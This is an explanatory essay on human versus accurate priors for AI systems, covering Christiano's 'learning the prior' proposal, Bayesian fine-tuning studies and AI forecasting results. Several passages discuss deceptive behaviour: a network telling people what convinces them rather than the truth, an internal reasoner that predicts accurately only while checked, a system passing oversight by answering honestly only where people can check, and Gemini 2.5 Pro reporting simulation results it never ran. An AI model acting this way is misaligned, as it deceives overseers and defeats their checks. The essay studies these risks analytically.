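The case is more mixed for a system that works with people. People have to explain less to an assistant that shares their expectations. Someone who asks for "a sensible flight", for example, relies on the assistant to expect that most travellers prefer low prices. But an assistant that neglects base rates in the same way a doctor does can't correct the doctor's error.

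For forecasting, human priors matter only if they make the forecasts more accurate. They may help when data are scarce, because people know a great deal that no dataset records. They may also make forecasts less accurate, as the students' prior for pharaohs would.

The hardest case is when an AI reasons on people's behalf and they can't check the result. Suppose it advises a government on whether a store for nuclear waste will leak within 1,000 years. If the AI starts from priors that people would find absurd, it may reach conclusions they would reject if they could follow the reasoning. But people's own priors about how rock and steel behave over 1,000 years may be poor.

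### Learning the prior

In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a method called "learning the prior" for cases like this. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains the idea with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the training photographs is on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", since this rule fits the training photographs. People would find it far more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

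People could apply their own prior if they studied all the training photographs, but there may be billions. Christiano's method searches instead for a background text, Z, that people find plausible and that also fits the data:

1. People judge how plausible a candidate text is before seeing the data. This gives Prior(Z).
2. People look at one training photograph at a time and, assuming the text is true, say how likely each label is. This gives P(y | x, Z), where x is the photograph and y its label.
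3. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a computer uses them to find the text with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all the training photographs.
4. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photographs.
5. A network learns from those labels and labels the remaining new photographs.

The score in step 3 is the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, so the text with the highest score has the highest posterior probability. Suppose the computer compares two texts, a snow rule and a breed rule, on ten photographs of huskies on snow. The snow rule fits slightly better because snow is easier to recognise than a breed.

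| Text | Prior | Probability of all ten labels | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies look like wolves | 0.01 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 0.0035 |
| Huskies are pictures with snow | 0.0001 | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 0.00006 |

With the human prior, the sensible text easily beats the snow rule. But with 86 such photographs the snow rule would overtake it, so a human prior prevents this mistake only if it is strong enough for the amount of data or the data include a few huskies without snow.

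The network in step 5 still has its own inductive bias. But people have already generalized from snow to grass, so the network only has to imitate their answers to questions from the same pool as the ones it learned from.

### Why Christiano distrusted a network's own prior

A network's inductive bias depends on details such as its design and training, and nobody chose these to match what people find plausible. The husky example shows one result of this. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes two further, more speculative worries.

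A network could learn to give either the true answer or the answer that people would find most convincing. Both policies score well on questions that people can check, but they could give different answers to questions that people can't check. The second policy may be simpler because it requires only knowledge of people, in which case training could favour it.

The other worry is that a network might come to contain a reasoner with aims of its own. The easiest way for a network with a poor prior to predict well may be to develop an internal reasoner with a better one. Christiano compares this to writing a long program in a clumsy language that makes the programmer type every character ten times. The shortest way to write it may be to define a better language first and then use that. The internal reasoner might predict accurately only because doing so served some other goal, and stop predicting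 accurately when nobody could check. Christiano hoped that a system with the right prior from the start would gain nothing from such a reasoner.

### When people's judgements of plausibility shift

The method depends on people having a stable Prior(Z). Suppose one wording of the question leads them to judge text Z1 four times as plausible as text Z2, while another leads them to judge the two equally plausible. Suppose also that the data are three times as probable under Z2. The first wording gives final odds of 4 to 3 for Z1, and the second gives 3 to 1 for Z2. The wording therefore determines which text people use for every later prediction.

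People's stated probabilities shift in this way, as they did when a question about natural deaths listed heart attacks and cancer. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible instead of asking for numbers. Comparisons are easier for people, but they also change with the wording. The conjunction fallacy could also bias the search towards long texts, since an extra detail can make a text seem more plausible while making it less probable.

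Small shifts do no harm when people have a strong and sensible preference. If one wording gives the wolf-like dog odds of 100 to 1 over the snow rule and another gives 1,000 to 1, both will usually select the same text. The danger is greatest where people have only weak opinions, as they do on many questions they can't check.

The probability of a long text is harder to judge. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.004%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. Nobody can work out how 1,000 statements depend on one another, so *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers whether people could judge a few at a time and combine the results.

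The probabilities of single statements and pairs don't determine how often three statements are all true. Suppose you roll a fair four-sided die, and consider the statements "it landed on 1 or 2", "it landed on 1 or 3" and "it landed on 1 or 4". Each is true half the time, any two are both true a quarter of the time, and all three are true a quarter of the time. If you replace the last statement with "it landed on 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three are never true together. More complicated examples show that knowing the probabilities for larger groups isn't enough either.

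### What became of the proposal

With a short text, the method can at best match a person who has read a few pages of advice. A network trained directly on the data could easily do better. Christiano therefore considered texts the size of a library. AI systems would find the relevant passages, or debate what the text implies while a person judges.

Barnes doubts that words can express everything a network has learned. A blind person who had to label photographs from written instructions alone would need rules for every pixel, but they could do well with a network whose parts had labels such as "detects floppy ears". Barnes therefore suggests that Z could be a network with notes on what its parts do. The notes might, for example, mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the part responds to white ground and ignores ears and fur.

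About a year after his original proposal, Christiano wrote that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the untrusted network. Geoffrey Irving reached a similar view in 2022. If Z has to do this, the proposal becomes hard to distinguish from Microscope AI, a plan in which researchers study a trained network to extract the knowledge it contains instead of using it directly. Barnes said in an interview that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

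Even a working version might not remove the original danger. Rohin Shah pointed out that a network could answer as people would while having some other aim. Testing can also miss rare failures. If a network gives a disastrous answer to a random one in 10,000 questions, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test answers include none, and a 63% chance that the next 10,000 answers include at least one.

The proposal still helps explain what "the right prior" might mean. Christiano wanted the prior that people would endorse. That is closer to the judgement a person reaches after reflection, which is Good's subjective probability, than to their first answers, so copying the forecaster's 70% and 40% wouldn't produce it.

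### Teaching models to update correctly

A developer could instead aim for an AI that updates its beliefs correctly, whether or not people do. Linlu Qiu and colleagues developed *Bayesian teaching*, which trains a language model to copy an ideal Bayesian reasoner. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what such training changes inside the model.

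The task has five rounds. In each, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each feature a fixed weight that is hidden from the model. One copy of the language model Gemma 2 9B was trained on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the weights are hidden from the assistant too.

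The copy trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices and 33% for guessing. One possible reason is that true choices depend on information the model couldn't have had. If the evidence gives flight A a 60% chance of being the user's favourite and flight B 40%, the true choice will be B in 40% of such cases. The assistant recommends A every time, so its recommendations are more consistent training data.

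This comparison favours the Bayesian-trained copy, since it measures agreement with the assistant that copy was trained to imitate. The internal evidence is more informative. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, and found that the Bayesian-trained copy's beliefs were closer to the assistant's. When they transferred those beliefs to the other copy, it agreed with the assistant more often, though still less often than the Bayesian-trained copy did. So the training seems to have done more than make the copy behave as if it had such beliefs, at least for this task.

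Correct updating still requires a prior. Suppose a traveller chooses an expensive flight, and someone who likes high prices is three times as likely to do this as someone who dislikes them. An assistant that starts with a 50% chance that the traveller likes high prices will raise it to 75%. One that starts with 5% will raise it to only 14%. Both follow Bayes' rule, but if 5% of travellers like high prices, the second will give better advice. Its prior about people is accurate, which is different from sharing the priors that people hold.

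Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models can update correctly without special training. In one test, the models identified invented proteins. They received a prior over eight protein classes and an exact description of how six kinds of experiment worked, then chose experiments and updated on the results. In another test, the models asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, and the researchers checked whether each model's final probabilities agreed with its own judgements about the individual answers.

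By the end of both tests, models that had to answer immediately gave the right answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments or questions. When the models could reason first, they came very close to the exact probabilities in the protein test, and the best model matched the Bayesian reasoner's success. In the animal test, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

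A harder version of the protein test had no exact formula, so the models needed to simulate the experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported the results of simulations it hadn't run. When given a programming tool, it ran the simulations and matched the Bayesian reasoner.

Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for related probabilities about future events. When they asked in separate conversations, most sets of answers were incoherent. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave incoherent answers in 3 of 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one. The newer models that Potash tested were much more consistent, even across separate questions. But coherence and correct updating don't guarantee good priors, and in the protein test the researchers supplied the prior.

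Earlier models often failed at the simpler task of ignoring irrelevant evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 irrelevant passages along with science questions. The model's average confidence fell from 85% to 71%, when it should have stayed the same.

### AI and human forecasters

Forecasting tests whether an AI system's probabilities are accurate, because the outcomes eventually become known. The usual human standard is *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting events. An early analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters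 scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed, though the results didn't show that AI systems were better. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human results came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that in April superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its objection to the old baseline is reasonable, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

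The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasters trailed ten human professionals by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had trailed by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. An AI system won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

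These results weaken the case for giving a forecasting system typical human priors, since AI systems now rival superforecasters, people chosen for their unusual accuracy. But people's combined judgement remains valuable evidence. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench questions that came with a market price, which reflects traders' estimate of the probability. By August, no forecaster on the site had clearly beaten the prices it received. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. A sensible forecasting system could therefore take a price of 30% as its prior and change it only for evidence that the traders seem to have missed.

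### Whose priors

Some philosophers think human priors don't need to be justified by forecasting records. In *Epistemology, anthropocentrism and Natural Law*, Pruss (2015) argues that the right priors depend on what kind of creature is reasoning. After meeting three dangerous tigers, one creature may conclude that all tigers are dangerous, while a more cautious one waits for further evidence. Pruss thinks neither attitude is right for every creature, because the best balance between seeing patterns quickly and avoiding false ones depends on how a creature lives.

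Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, discusses priors that favour short descriptions, such as those in Solomonoff induction. The length of a description depends on the language. If each extra symbol halves the prior, a hypothesis that takes 10 symbols in one language and 20 in another has a prior 1,024 times as high in the first. A language in which only fairies had short descriptions would make fairies very likely. We can't insist on the language that best fits nature's real categories, because finding those categories is one of the purposes of science. Pruss recommends a language that suits human beings as communicators.

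Relying on human priors might not lead to the truth. Pruss replies that human nature may require some trust in itself, and that a good God who loves the truth would have made it trustworthy. People who don't believe in God could appeal to natural selection instead. Pruss accepts that argument for matters that affected our ancestors' survival, but thinks it helps much less with modern physics.

Human priors probably deserve the most trust when they concern other people. Brian Cutter, commenting on Pruss's earlier post, points out that people confidently read feelings from one another's faces. Intelligent space worms that expressed feelings quite differently should be more hesitant to do so, even after seeing the same faces. An AI system that reads faces has good reason to use the human prior, but this reason doesn't extend to particle physics.

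The economist Robin Hanson argues that people should also consider where their priors came from. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains his argument. Suppose a brother gives a new business an 80% chance of success and his sister gives it 40%, and they differ only because he inherited a gene for optimism. Siblings inherit such genes at random, so having the gene doesn't make optimism more accurate in his case. Hanson concludes that the brother can't accept this and also keep his 80%, and that both siblings should move towards the average for the species.

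Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about Hanson's paper, objected with the example of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether it will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to treat that toss as a good guide to other coins, which it isn't. Dai also complained that Hanson doesn't explain how a robot with a bad prior could get a better one. Hanson seems right that the robot has a reason to doubt its prior, but that reason alone isn't enough to determine what it should believe instead.

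One commenter adds that the species average may be no more accurate than a person's own prior. Someone who has already compared their past forecasts with events and corrected for excess optimism doesn't need to correct again on learning about the gene. This advice is useful for AI developers too, because two copies of a network that start training from different random weights may end up with different priors. A copy's record of past predictions is a better reason to prefer it than its closeness to an average.

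Many differences between people are systematic. If trains are usually on time in one city and often late in another, residents of the two cities should have different priors about delays, and an average prior would suit neither group. Cultures may differ in the same way, but the experiments on priors provide little evidence about this. Lewandowsky and colleagues, for instance, tested only people in Australia and Louisiana.

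Christiano's method would also have to combine the priors of different people, and how it did so could change the result. Suppose one person gives Z1 odds of 99 to 1 over Z2, and another gives Z1 odds of 1 to 4. Averaging their probabilities for Z1, 99% and 20%, gives odds of about 1.5 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 5 to 1. If the data favour Z2 by 3 to 1, Christiano's method would select Z2 using the first average and Z1 using the second.

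### Modelling human priors without adopting them

A developer can build a system that uses the most accurate priors available for its own conclusions and keeps a separate model of what people expect. In the medical test example, it would answer 9% and also predict that a doctor who ignores the base rate will say about 90%. It could then explain the answer by counting patients, which helped people solve such problems in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment.

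For most uses, it is better to target both human priors and accurate ones than either alone. The system can then simulate people's judgements when a user asks for a simulation, and correct those judgements when the user wants the truth. Doing both may require separately trained models, since training language models towards correct answers tends to make them less human-like.

The difficulty returns where people can't check the answers. Suppose people check 100 of a system's answers, and in every case the true answer is also the one they expected. The system would get full marks whether it reported its own conclusions or what it predicted people would expect. Developers could add questions that people usually get wrong, such as the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, so that a system that always gave the expected answer would fail. But a system that gave the expected answer only when people couldn't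 check would still pass.
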